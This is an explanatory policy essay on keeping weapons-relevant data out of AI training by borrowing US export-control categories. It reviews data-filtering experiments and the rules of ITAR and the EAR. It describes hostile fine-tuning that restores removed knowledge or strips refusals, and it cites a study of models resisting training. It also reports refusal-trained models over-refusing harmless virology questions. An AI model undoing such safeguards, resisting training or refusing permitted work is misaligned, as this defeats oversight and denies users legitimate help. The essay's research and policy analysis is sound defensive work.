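# Using legal data classification to keep dangerous-capability data out of AI training

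## What a legal gate on training data would have to do

A training-data gate is a rule, and a procedure for applying it, that keeps specified data out of an AI model's training. In AI safety, its purpose is to limit dangerous capabilities, meaning a model's ability to give material help with mass-casualty weapons, serious cyberattacks or comparable harm. Export control law and Chinese data law already sort information into tiers and attach duties to each tier. Machine-learning researchers have found that a model trained without certain documents is weaker in the field those documents cover. Whether the legal tiers could be used to decide which documents to leave out is an open practical question.

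If a statute bars some documents from training, a developer with a billion documents needs to know which ones are barred, whom to ask about doubtful cases, and what happens when it gets some wrong, as it will at that scale. The regulator's problem is checking compliance after training, when the developer has a very large file of numbers to show and nobody can read a list of training documents from it.

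### Where the documents come from

A frontier model (one at or near the limit of current capability) starts as a network of numerical parameters, called weights, with more or less random values. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer runs a very large body of general data through the network and adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Most of what the model can recall about chemistry or tax law comes from this stage. The developer later fine-tunes the model by training it further on smaller, chosen sets of examples, which turns a predictor of text into something that answers questions and carries out tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards success. Developers usually call fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together post-training.

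Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training dataset that began with 245 billion web pages from commercial suppliers and Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Removing exact duplicates left 97 billion documents. The company then filtered these further, added large collections of code and scientific text, and pretrained the model on 23.8 trillion tokens in about three weeks. The imagined billion documents would be roughly one per cent of the deduplicated web documents.

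Training data includes more than web pages. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of what they trained on, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists public datasets, pages the company's crawler collected between about March 2013 and May 2026, private datasets from third parties, conversations from users who have not opted out, material written by hired professionals, and synthetic text from earlier OpenAI models. The synthetic text matters for a gate because, if an older model learned something the law now restricts, its output could carry that into the new model. A filter based on a list of forbidden sources would not catch it.

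A statute would also have to name the stages of training it covers, because guarding pretraining alone would not be enough. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by over 100 experts with nominees from more than 30 countries, finds that capability improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

### Filters and their two kinds of error

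A pretraining filter is software that removes documents, or parts of documents, before pretraining begins. The crudest kind searches for words on a list. A more capable kind uses a classifier, a smaller model that gives each document a score. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that Anthropic researchers built to find text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It scores each document for harmfulness, and the developer discards those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more dangerous text but also more harmless text.

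A filter can make two kinds of error: removing a harmless document (a false positive) or letting a restricted one through (a false negative). The number of each depends heavily on prevalence, the share of documents that are restricted. Take some invented but plausible figures. Suppose that one document in 10,000 is restricted, so that a billion documents include 100,000 restricted ones, and that the filter catches 95 per cent of these while wrongly flagging one per cent of everything else. It misses 5,000 restricted documents and removes about ten million harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of the documents it removes are restricted. A developer using this filter could not comply with a statute that required "no restricted data", while a statute that required "reasonable efforts" would let the developer decide how many of each error to accept.

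False positives do real harm, and they affect some fields more than others. When Reflection AI tested a widely used set of quality filters on the technical web text it had already judged worth keeping, the filters would have removed 80 to 88 per cent of the tokens in each of three fields, about 1.8 trillion in all. Those filters are designed to remove badly formed pages, not weapons information. But rules written for ordinary prose can wrongly flag mathematics and code, and a safety filter can wrongly flag ordinary virology in much the same way.

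It may be unclear what counts as an error when classifying dual-use text, which serves both harmless and harmful ends. General knowledge of how to grow cells helps a vaccine researcher and could help a poisoner. Chen and colleagues treat it as an open question how far anyone can target the harmful part alone. Someone other than the engineer tuning the threshold has to decide what it should separate.

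### Open-weight and closed models

The importance of the filter depends on how the developer releases the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people use the model through a website or programming interface, so it can check requests, block answers and give some users more access than others. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces a single underlying model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone, while organizations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. The knowledge is in the weights in both cases, but Anthropic controls who can use it.

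The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Users can then run the model on their own machines, without the developer's checks, and fine-tune it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data is one of the few protections that could still work after release. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), an experiment with models of 6.9 billion parameters, found that filtered models resisted a good deal of retraining. A legislator might reasonably want a stricter gate for open weights than for closed ones, but the developer has to filter before training and may not decide how to release the model until afterwards.

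### The parts of a classification regime

A classification regime is a body of law that sorts information into categories or tiers and attaches duties to each. Any such regime needs a category, someone with authority to decide what falls in it, a duty, a penalty for breach, and a way to detect breaches. A rule against training AI on detailed methods for making a pathogen spread more easily would need all five.

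The law's wording would define the category, and much would depend on how "detailed" is interpreted. The decider could be a government agency, the author of each document or the developer itself. An agency could not read everything, since at one minute per document, a billion documents would take one official about 8,300 working years. In practice software would classify nearly every document, and the developer would probably have written that software, so the law would have to specify whether its classifications count. The duty might be to remove the document from one training run, to delete it altogether, or to report having found it. The penalty would have to be large enough to matter to a company that spends fortunes on a single run. Compliance would be harder to check than under secrecy law, where a breach often leaves a trace such as an email or a leaked file, because training on a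 forbidden document slightly changes billions of weights.

Anyone hoping to borrow an existing regime for a gate can put it to three tests.

- **Can it define the data?** Two competent people, or two programs, should usually reach the same verdict on the same document. The category also has to pick out the text that actually makes a model dangerous, which a perfectly clear category may fail to do.
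- **Can it enforce the exclusion?** The duty has to fall on someone who is able to remove the data before training starts, and whom a court or agency can reach.
- **Can it audit the exclusion?** An outsider should be able to establish, without simply taking the developer's word, that the restricted data stayed out.

A regime can do well on one of these and badly on the rest, so a single overall grade would not mean much.

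### Controlling transfer and controlling learning

The legal regimes and the proposed gate regulate different acts. Most classification law controls who may receive information. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules on military exports, mainly restrict who may receive technical data, meaning controlled information about weapons and other defense articles. An engineer at a contractor may study a controlled drawing for years, but commits an offence by sending it to an unauthorized person.

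Training fits this pattern badly. A developer that lawfully holds the drawing, and trains a model on it in its own data centre with its own authorized staff, has apparently sent nothing to anybody. Yet the model may then be able to explain the drawing to anyone who asks. A prosecutor might treat that explanation, or the release of the weights, as the transfer. Fear of prosecution might lead developers to filter their training data, but the rule itself would still be about what comes out of the model. A gate would restrict what a model may be trained on, even when the developer has every right to possess the data. It would also have to cover documents that are not secret, because so much training data comes from the open web.

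EU copyright law already has a rule on learning from data. It lets rightsholders reserve their works from text and data mining, and many websites signal a refusal through robots.txt, a small file of instructions for crawlers. OpenAI says that its crawler respects such instructions, including those against using a page for training, and that it takes steps to apply the same signals to public web datasets compiled by others. In the second case, the company already has the pages, so the signal limits only how it uses them.

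The precedent is useful mainly for showing what a gate on dangerous data would lack. With robots.txt, defining the restricted data takes almost no work, because the site's owner decides what to restrict and records the decision in a form software can read. Rightsholders also have a motive to look for violations, and they can sue. Nobody has put a comparable label on hazardous passages in microbiology papers, and the scientists who write those papers mostly want people to read them.

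### What developers do now

Whether to filter for dangerous capabilities is currently largely the developer's choice. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how the companies plan to manage risks from more capable models. They also note that most risk management remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law.

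OpenAI made one of the more specific public statements about filtering in 2025, in the model card (the technical description that accompanies a release) for its open-weight model. It wrote that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing the CBRN filters from its earlier GPT-4o model. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes this statement, along with a complaint from Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about such things.

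Developers have not become much more forthcoming about filtering. The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering, which names only personal information as a target. The EU summary for the same model mentions "safety filtering" several times without describing it. It gives a little more detail on illegal content, which OpenAI says it screens for with measures that may include keyword rules, matching against known files, and classifiers. So at least one leading developer already filters training data by a legal category, content unlawful under EU law. It publishes no error rates and no count of what it removed. The category would also miss much of what a gate is meant to keep out, since an accurate account of how a toxin works may be legal to publish.

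Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives no more detail. It describes filtering only as "deduplication and classification", without specifying what the classifiers detect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the next version's card, found no meaningful differences in the training section. Anthropic also judged that the 5.1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesize a known chemical or biological weapon. A regulator would need to know whether the company tried to filter out such knowledge and enough remained, or did not try and relied on safeguards at the point of use, but the training section does not contain this information.

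Among these documents, Reflection AI's gives the most detailed account of a data pipeline. It covers Beam, an open-weight model, the kind for which filtering should matter most. The company writes in its introduction that pretraining "filtered harmful content". The safety section defines this content as sexual and similar "not safe for work" material and personal data. It lists tailored detection for individual harms as a future plan, which suggests that Beam had none. Reflection AI defends the release by arguing that Beam adds only limited biological and chemical weapons risk beyond that of open-weight models already available. That may well be right, but an argument about marginal risk would not help a developer with a statutory duty to keep dangerous-capability data out of training.

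### Earlier proposals to govern AI through its data

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) already argued that regulators should consider the size and content of datasets when judging risk. It objected to laws that single out models by size or by the amount of computation used in training, such as the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. In its example, a specialized model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 on a standard test of marking out objects in images, while a general model with 3 billion scored 73.4. This shows that small models can beat large ones on a narrow task, though outlining objects is quite different from developing weapons. The paper also defines data more broadly than a training-data gate could cover, because its definition includes whatever a model looks up while in use.

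In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) list "data input controls and audits" among nine safety practices that a regulator might require, and ask how specific each requirement should be. Precise rules are easier to enforce but go out of date and encourage box-ticking, while broad principles adapt better but give developers less certainty. They recommend starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, and moving towards rules as regulators gain expertise. This advice is hard to follow for a gate, because software cannot apply a principle until somebody has turned it into labelled examples and a threshold. A law that only required developers to "keep dangerous data out" would leave that work to them.

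## What removing data does to a language model

Keeping certain documents out of training data is worthwhile only if it makes a model less able to help someone do harm. It might not, because the model could infer the missing facts from related ones or learn them from passages the filter missed, and anyone who has the weights can train the missing material back in. Since the summer of 2025, several teams have tested the effect of removing data by pretraining models from scratch. Their models are small by current standards, and most of the evidence concerns biology or medicine.

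### A word list and a classifier

*Deep Ignorance*, a joint project of the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University, gives the fullest public account of such an experiment. The team wanted a model that knew little about the biology behind bioweapons and as much as usual about everything else. It started from 24,453 documents on that biology, which another group had collected for research on making models forget things. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, extracted key terms from these documents to make a blocklist, and a program then searched all the training data for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 91.6 per cent of the pretraining data, were kept without further checks.

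The rest could go on to a second stage, where a classifier scored each document on its content. The team had trained this classifier on 198,184 labelled examples. The second stage was meant to restore harmless documents, such as a kitchen hygiene leaflet that may mention pathogens twice. Because the classifier had so few documents to score, it needed only an estimated 0.83 per cent as much computation as training the model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end processors.

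The team trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens in "annealing", a final phase of pretraining that gives extra weight to instructional and specialist text. The team used two filters. The strong filter removed every document the blocklist caught, without using the classifier, which came to 8.42 per cent of the web documents and 9.36 per cent of the annealing documents. The weak filter treated the web text the same way but used the classifier on the annealing data, where the share removed fell to 4.96 per cent.

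In both versions, the word list alone determined what was left out of the model's first 500 billion training tokens. This should interest legislators because a word list takes little computing power to run, and anyone can check whether a developer used it. But the list is indiscriminate. In the annealing data, the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents that the list had caught. The team accepted this because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

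All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models were trained on some documents twice to match the unfiltered model's total.

### What the test measures

To test the models' knowledge, the team used WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. *Exploration Hacking* (2026), a study of whether models can resist training, reports that the full benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions written by experts: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. The biology questions cover topics such as viral genetics, enhanced pathogens and the history of bioterrorism. One is about which mutations repeatedly appeared when H5N1 influenza became airborne in a mammal.

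The "Proxy" in WMDP-Bio's name means that its questions cover knowledge close to weapons work but harmless enough to publish, because a benchmark of real weapons instructions would itself be a hazard. A high score shows that a model can recall facts a weapon-maker might want, but not that it could guide someone through growing an agent, noticing that a batch had failed and working out why. *Deep Ignorance* states that WMDP-Bio does not measure such abilities directly, and that they may depend on other skills, such as interpreting images and using tools. A low score is probably more informative, since a model that lacks the background facts is unlikely to be a good guide, but it is still indirect evidence.

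The question format is also a problem. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25 per cent, but the team found that always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent. The team therefore made two stricter versions. The first excludes every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868 questions. The second has 1,076 questions and uses a cloze format, in which the model never sees the options side by side and the researchers compare the probability it assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question.

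Another reason for caution in applying these results to a law is that the documents that supplied the blocklist belong to the same project as the test questions, so the filter's target closely matched the test. The team says it took the benchmark as its goal and did not address where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable knowledge. A statute would have to draw that line without an existing set of questions to define it.

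### Ignorance that survives retraining

The filtered models scored at about chance on the cloze questions. They scored further above chance on the multiple-choice version, possibly because they had learned general tricks for answering such questions, but still did worse than the unfiltered model. The team found no loss in abilities unrelated to biology when it tested the models on 53 academic subjects, common sense and reading comprehension.

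At this point filtering had done about as well as circuit breaking, a method that developers apply after pretraining to scramble a model's internal processing of harmful text. The team then tested tamper resistance, which is how much further training it takes to restore a capability that a safeguard removed. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, a step being one update of the weights on a small batch of text. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the biology text that filtering had removed. Circuit breaking failed even when the team fine-tuned on harmless Wikipedia articles, as an ordinary customer might, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

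The attack's ten thousand steps took about 17 hours on two processors. The researchers concede that this is a small amount of computation in absolute terms and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands. They put more weight on the scarcity of good training material. Making the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000, and a truly dangerous collection would presumably be harder to assemble.

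A developer who filters training data properly ends up with a collection of the most dangerous documents in that data, which an attacker would want for fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* withheld its own collection. A law that required every developer to keep such a collection would also need rules for guarding it.

### Dangerous text supplied later

A filtered model can still use dangerous text that it is given. To measure this, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert alone but trivial with the abstract at hand. In the closed-book version of the test, models saw only the question. The open-book version added the abstract, and the filtered models did well on it.

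A search tool creates the same situation in everyday use. It fetches a page and adds it to the model's input, so the model can use a fact that the filter kept out of its weights. Circuit breaking helped here because it made models worse at using biological text, even when the text contained the answer. But when the researchers first fine-tuned a model and then gave it the abstract, none of the defences they tried worked.

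*Deep Ignorance* argues that if the information can be found by searching, a person could find it without the model, so the model adds little. This seems right for a single fact in an abstract. It is less convincing for a task that requires reading fifty papers and reconciling their methods, because most of the model's help would be in doing the reading.

A filtered model can still work with restricted papers when it is given them, which can be useful to a company that controls access. The provider could connect the model to a library of such papers for vetted virologists only, and withdraw the library from anyone who abused it. One model would then serve both vetted virologists and everyone else. This works only for closed models, because anyone who downloads open weights can supply any text they like. The law could therefore restrict both what a closed model is trained on and what it may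 look up. For an open-weight model it could restrict only the training data, and the open-book results show how much a filtered model can still do when given the restricted text.

### A weaker result from a narrower filter

Anthropic's experiment, published in the same month, had a much smaller effect. Chen and colleagues pretrained pairs of models, one on data filtered for CBRN weapons content and one on unfiltered data with the same number of examples. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. The study describes this as a 33 per cent reduction, because it counts only the part of the score above the 25 per cent that guessing would give:

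(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.67

In Anthropic's experiment, the unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge to remove, and about two-thirds of it remained after filtering. Scores on prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly. The two experiments used different models, data and tests, so no single cause clearly explains the gap between their results. One plausible cause is that *Deep Ignorance* filtered more broadly. It removed a twelfth of its documents for containing a couple of suspicious words, while Anthropic's researchers tried to pick out harmful text specifically.

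The researchers compared six classifiers. They had no labelled data, so they tested the classifiers on documents written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, performed best, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that get flagged; 1 is perfect.) A much smaller model, fine-tuned on examples, scored 0.94 and was small enough to run on the whole dataset. But when the researchers filtered with the small model first and used Sonnet as a second check, CBRN knowledge slightly increased. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. An agency that approved filters on classification scores alone could therefore have approved one that did not improve safety.

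### Removing tokens instead of documents

Both experiments removed whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that documents are the wrong unit to filter. They note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from English web pages that quoted a sentence or two of it. A model can learn dangerous facts the same way, from a paragraph in an otherwise harmless article. To catch every such paragraph, a document filter has to discard a great many harmless articles.

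The researchers' models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. A small classifier labeled each token as medical or not, using the words on both sides because a word like "virus" can refer to a disease or to software. They then tried two ways of filtering the medical tokens. In "loss masking", the tokens stay in the model's context, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In "removal", a neutral placeholder replaces them. For any given reduction in medical knowledge, token filtering did less damage to biology knowledge than document filtering did.

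The result that has attracted most interest concerns scale. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The authors took each filtered model's loss on medical text and asked how little computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally well:

slowdown = computation spent on the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

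Across models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering set larger models back further. The largest model trained with document filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model that had received about one-thirtieth of the training. With token removal, the largest model did only as well as an unfiltered model that had received less than one seven-thousandth of the training, and it scored close to chance on medical exam questions.

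A similar pattern appeared in later work with models of up to 5 billion parameters. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found that removing virology text put larger models further behind unfiltered models of the same size. But they also note that the larger filtered models were still better at virology than the smaller ones. This matters to regulators because public safety depends on how capable a model remains after filtering, and that capability may grow even as filtering holds back a larger share of what the model would otherwise have learned.

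Rathi and Radford also suggest that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past the filter. They call for tests on models larger than 7 billion parameters. Until someone runs those tests, we can only guess whether the trend holds for frontier models.

Token filtering also makes it harder to say whether data has been excluded. If a developer blanks out forty words in an article, the rest of the article is still used in training. With loss masking, the model also processes those forty words but is not trained to produce them. Whether the developer has excluded the article depends on whether the law restricts documents, information or learning. A rule written with documents in mind would push developers towards removing whole documents, which is a blunter method.

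### Methods that keep the dangerous text

Some newer methods train on the material a gate would remove. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) starts with ordinary filtering, again with medicine as the stand-in. A classifier ranks documents by medical content, and the researchers drop the top fifth of the data, measured in tokens. They then use the most medical quarter of the dropped data for what they call suppression. After every 50 normal training steps, the model gets one step on this text that pushes its predictions away from the correct words.

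Tamper resistance was measured as the number of tokens of medical text each model had to be fine-tuned on to reach the unfiltered model's loss.

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone (tokens) | Filtering with suppression (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million |

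Suppression made the largest model about 20 times harder to restore, and did little harm to general text prediction and somewhat more to biology. But the attacks in the study defeated every safeguard, and even two million tokens is a trivial amount of training.

The results for filtering alone seem to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, whose filtered models withstood 305 million tokens. The models differ in size, but the bigger difference is in how recovery was measured. Glarou and Jaggi count tokens until a filtered model predicts unseen medical papers as well as the unfiltered one does, and some of that recovery may be only the model adapting to the vocabulary and style of medical journals. *Deep Ignorance* tested models with factual questions, and facts probably take longer to relearn. A regulation that set a minimum for tamper resistance would therefore have to specify the test as well as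 the threshold.

Token Inoculation removes no data. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) continued pretraining finished models on the biology documents from the WMDP project, placing a special marker before each sentence that scored as hazardous. They then fine-tuned the models to give the real answer to hazardous questions when the marker was present and to refuse the same questions when it was absent. The company serving the model never inserts the marker, so the public gets refusals. In tests, typing the marker as a user only made refusals more common.

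Token Inoculation reduced a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 79.2 to 17.9 per cent, which is below chance because the model was declining to answer. Its average score on general-knowledge and biology questions fell from 79.7 to 74.2 per cent. Refusal training on the same questions without the marked answers reduced WMDP-Bio accuracy to 1.9 per cent, but the general score fell to 47.9 per cent because the model also refused harmless questions. The Token Inoculation model still refused 30 per cent of ordinary virology questions when asked for free-form replies instead of given answer options.

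Lee and colleagues conclude that the more a model knows about what it must refuse, the more precisely it refuses, which counts against a gate on training data. They varied the share of marked answers that were correct from 30 to 100 per cent and found that models which retained more hazardous knowledge were more selective in their refusals. The correlation was moderate (0.54 across 24 runs). An earlier finding by Rathi and Radford seems to point the other way. Their token-filtered model learned to refuse medical questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered one without refusing other requests, although their document-filtered model refused almost indiscriminately.

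The two findings can both be true. A model that has never learned any medicine can recognize a medical question as unfamiliar, which is enough to refuse the whole subject. It is not enough to tell a dangerous virology question from a student's, and Rathi and Radford's filtered models were poor at separating one branch of medicine from another. Exclusion may well be the wrong tool for a public model meant to discuss most virology and decline a small part of it. But the comparison in *Mark, Don't Erase* did not include a model pretrained on filtered data, and the paper assumes that the weights stay on the company's servers. Without exclusion, the model still contains the dangerous answers, and anyone with the weights could try to extract them.

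Roland and colleagues propose a method that falls between these. They train on everything but steer what the model learns from certain text, such as virology, into a separate block of weights, which the developer can delete before release or switch on for a trusted laboratory. Deleting the block worked about as well as never training on the text. When half of the data had no labels, the method worked better than filtering, because the filter let unlabelled virology through as ordinary text, while the method still sent much of it to the right block. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a similar advantage for a related technique when labels are wrong.

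A rule that required only exclusion would forbid all three methods, including one that makes filtering harder to undo. The legislator could instead require that the released model lack the capability and leave the means open, but compliance would then be judged by tests like WMDP, which have the weaknesses already described. Exclusion has the advantage that compliance depends only on whether restricted documents are in the training data. Suppression and marking both leave the restricted text in the data, so compliance depends on whether the developer handled it correctly at each of many thousands of steps.

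### Which capabilities depend on removable data

Filtering has worked better for some kinds of content than for others. Other researchers had filtered toxic and generally harmful text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to talk into bad behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* tested some of those models with its own attacks and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. The paper suggests that filtering works better on knowledge than on propensities. A fact about viral genetics is precise and appears in a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the fact. Being rude or going along with a harmful request takes no special knowledge, and a model can learn what it needs for either from almost any part of its training data. This hypothesis fits the results so far, and it suggests that a gate should cover only bodies of knowledge.

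Cyberattack skills are especially hard to remove by filtering data. Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model without about 40 million tokens of cybersecurity research papers, and it became worse at predicting such papers. They did not test whether it became worse at breaking into computer systems. They also removed Lisp, a little-used programming language, as a stand-in for specialized code, and the model became worse at Lisp but kept its ability in mainstream languages. That result is encouraging for dangerous code that is similarly specialized, but most attack software is written in ordinary languages, and finding a flaw to exploit it takes much the same skill as finding it to fix it. To keep that skill out, a developer would probably have to remove so much code that the model was no longer useful to programmers.

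A pretraining filter also doesn't stop a model from gaining programming skill in post-training. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic's account of the Roland experiments for general readers, says that some dual-use capabilities might be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. Cyber skill is probably one of them. Lee and colleagues got Token Inoculation to work on cybersecurity questions, but that method controls what a model outputs and doesn't remove the knowledge.

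Removing chemistry data ought to have effects more like those of removing biology data, since making a nerve agent depends on particular facts about particular compounds, but hardly anyone has checked. WMDP has only 408 chemistry questions, and Chen and colleagues report a single combined score, so their study cannot show whether chemical knowledge fell more or less than biological knowledge. The benchmark has no radiological or nuclear section, so their test left out two kinds of weapon that their filter covered. Roland and colleagues did remove nuclear physics papers, many from a US Department of Energy archive, and got results like those for cybersecurity, but again measured only text prediction. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the findings also hold for models trained on protein sequences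 instead of text.

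## What US export law counts as controlled information

The filtering experiments selected documents by subject. Under US export law, a document's status depends instead on whether its information helps someone make or use a product on a government list, and whether that information is already public. Public information is not controlled, so the controls exclude nearly everything that developers collect from the open web.

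US export law has two main sets of rules. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other defense articles. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use goods such as fermenters and precision machine tools, along with some less sensitive military items. An export lawyer checks the ITAR first, because whatever falls under them is generally outside the EAR.

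### Technical data under the ITAR

A lawyer classifying data starts with the US Munitions List, whose 21 categories run from firearms to spacecraft. In a 2025 rule in the Federal Register, the State Department described the listed items as providing "a critical military or intelligence advantage".

The ITAR controls information based on its connection to a listed item. The Code of Federal Regulations defines *technical data* to include information "required for the design, development, production, manufacture, assembly, operation" or upkeep of a defense article, such as blueprints, drawings, photographs and instructions. The rules also apply to companies that do not make weapons, so an AI developer that holds such a drawing has the same duties as the contractor that drew it.

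The definition excludes principles "commonly taught in schools, colleges, and universities", basic marketing information and general descriptions of a system. Anyone may therefore export a lesson on the aerodynamics of fins, but not the dimensions and tolerances of a particular missile's fins. Much engineering writing falls between the two. The Just Security article *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* notes that an expert typically needs hours to decide such a case.

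The definition also excludes anything in the public domain, which in the ITAR doesn't depend on whether copyright has expired. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* quotes the ITAR's definition: information "which is published and which is generally accessible or available to the public" through channels that include bookstores, libraries, patents and open conferences in the United States. The responsible government agency can also approve information for unlimited release. The ITAR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, exempts approved information from licensing even if nobody has published it yet.

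Another of the listed channels is fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The ITAR limit this to accredited universities and colleges in the United States. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a project loses the status if the university accepts restrictions on publishing the results, or if the government funds the work and attaches specific controls on who may see them. The idea comes from a presidential directive, NSDD-189, which Oklahoma State University quotes as separating openly shared science from proprietary research and industrial development. The exclusion exists to protect open science, including open research on dangerous pathogens.

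A company that cannot tell whether the ITAR cover its product can file a commodity jurisdiction request, which asks the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) to decide. This process suits a manufacturer that has one new night-vision lens and can wait some weeks, but it would be impractical for a developer with a billion documents. An official would need about 8,300 working years to read them at one minute each, or about half a million at one hour each.

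### "Technology" under the EAR

If the ITAR do not apply, the lawyer turns to the Commerce Control List. COGR's *Presentation on Deemed Export Controls*, which is old but still useful, explains how to read the beginning of each entry's number. In 6A002, the 6 stands for lasers and sensors, the A for equipment and components, and the whole number for optical sensors. Other letters stand for materials (C), software (D) and technology (E). The digit after the letter usually gives the reason for control: 1 for missiles, 2 for nuclear weapons, and 3 for chemical and biological weapons.

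"Technology" is the EAR's counterpart to technical data, and means information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Most entries control only the technology "required" for a listed item. This test comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that information meets the test only if someone needs it to give the item the performance or features that put it on the list. The EAR repeat the Arrangement's wording, which limits control to the portion of the information "peculiarly responsible" for that performance or those features. A general book on machining fails the test because it would help someone build an uncontrolled pump as much as a controlled one.

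This standard is demanding and quite unlike the one a pretraining filter uses. *Deep Ignorance* removed documents that contained two suspicious terms. A BIS official would want to know which listed item the document was about, which of its features put it on the list, and whether the passage explained how to achieve that feature. Software can probably help with some of this. IAPS's *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* describes promising early results from language models that assigned items to export-control categories, but recommends testing on more realistic inputs and a wider range of items. Sorting products by their specifications is also easier than sorting web pages, most of which have nothing to do with any listed product.

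The EAR treat more information as public than the ITAR do. Under *Published*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, unclassified technology is no longer subject to the EAR once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", including on open websites. The EAR also have a wider exclusion for research, which covers technology that comes out of fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* points out that the research need not take place at a university.

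Neither research exclusion covers the information that researchers use as input. Under a note in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), controlled technology released to researchers for their work does not qualify. The University of Hawaii tells its staff that a project's "output data" may be open to foreign nationals while the sponsor's "input data" stays restricted. If a university trained a model on a sponsor's controlled files, publishing a paper about the model would not remove the controls on those files.

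### The entries for weapons of mass destruction

The two lists divide the dangerous fields between them. The entries below are examples, and each field has many more.

| Field | Munitions List | Commerce Control List |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Category XIV: pathogens modified to, for instance, defeat medical treatment | 1C351: named pathogens and toxins; 1E001: technology to develop or produce them |
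| Chemistry | Category XIV: warfare agents such as sarin | 1C350: precursor chemicals; 1E350: technology for plants that make them |
| Nuclear | Category XVI: articles related to nuclear weapons | 3A233: certain mass spectrometers; 3E201: technology for using them |
| Missiles | Category IV: missiles, rockets and launch vehicles | 9A101: certain jet engines; 9E101: technology to develop or produce them |

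Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information* lists a further set of rules for nuclear information, the Energy Department's regulations on assistance to foreign atomic energy activities (10 CFR Part 810). These have their own exclusion for publicly available information. On cyberattacks, the Commerce list includes technology to develop "intrusion software", with exceptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to incidents.

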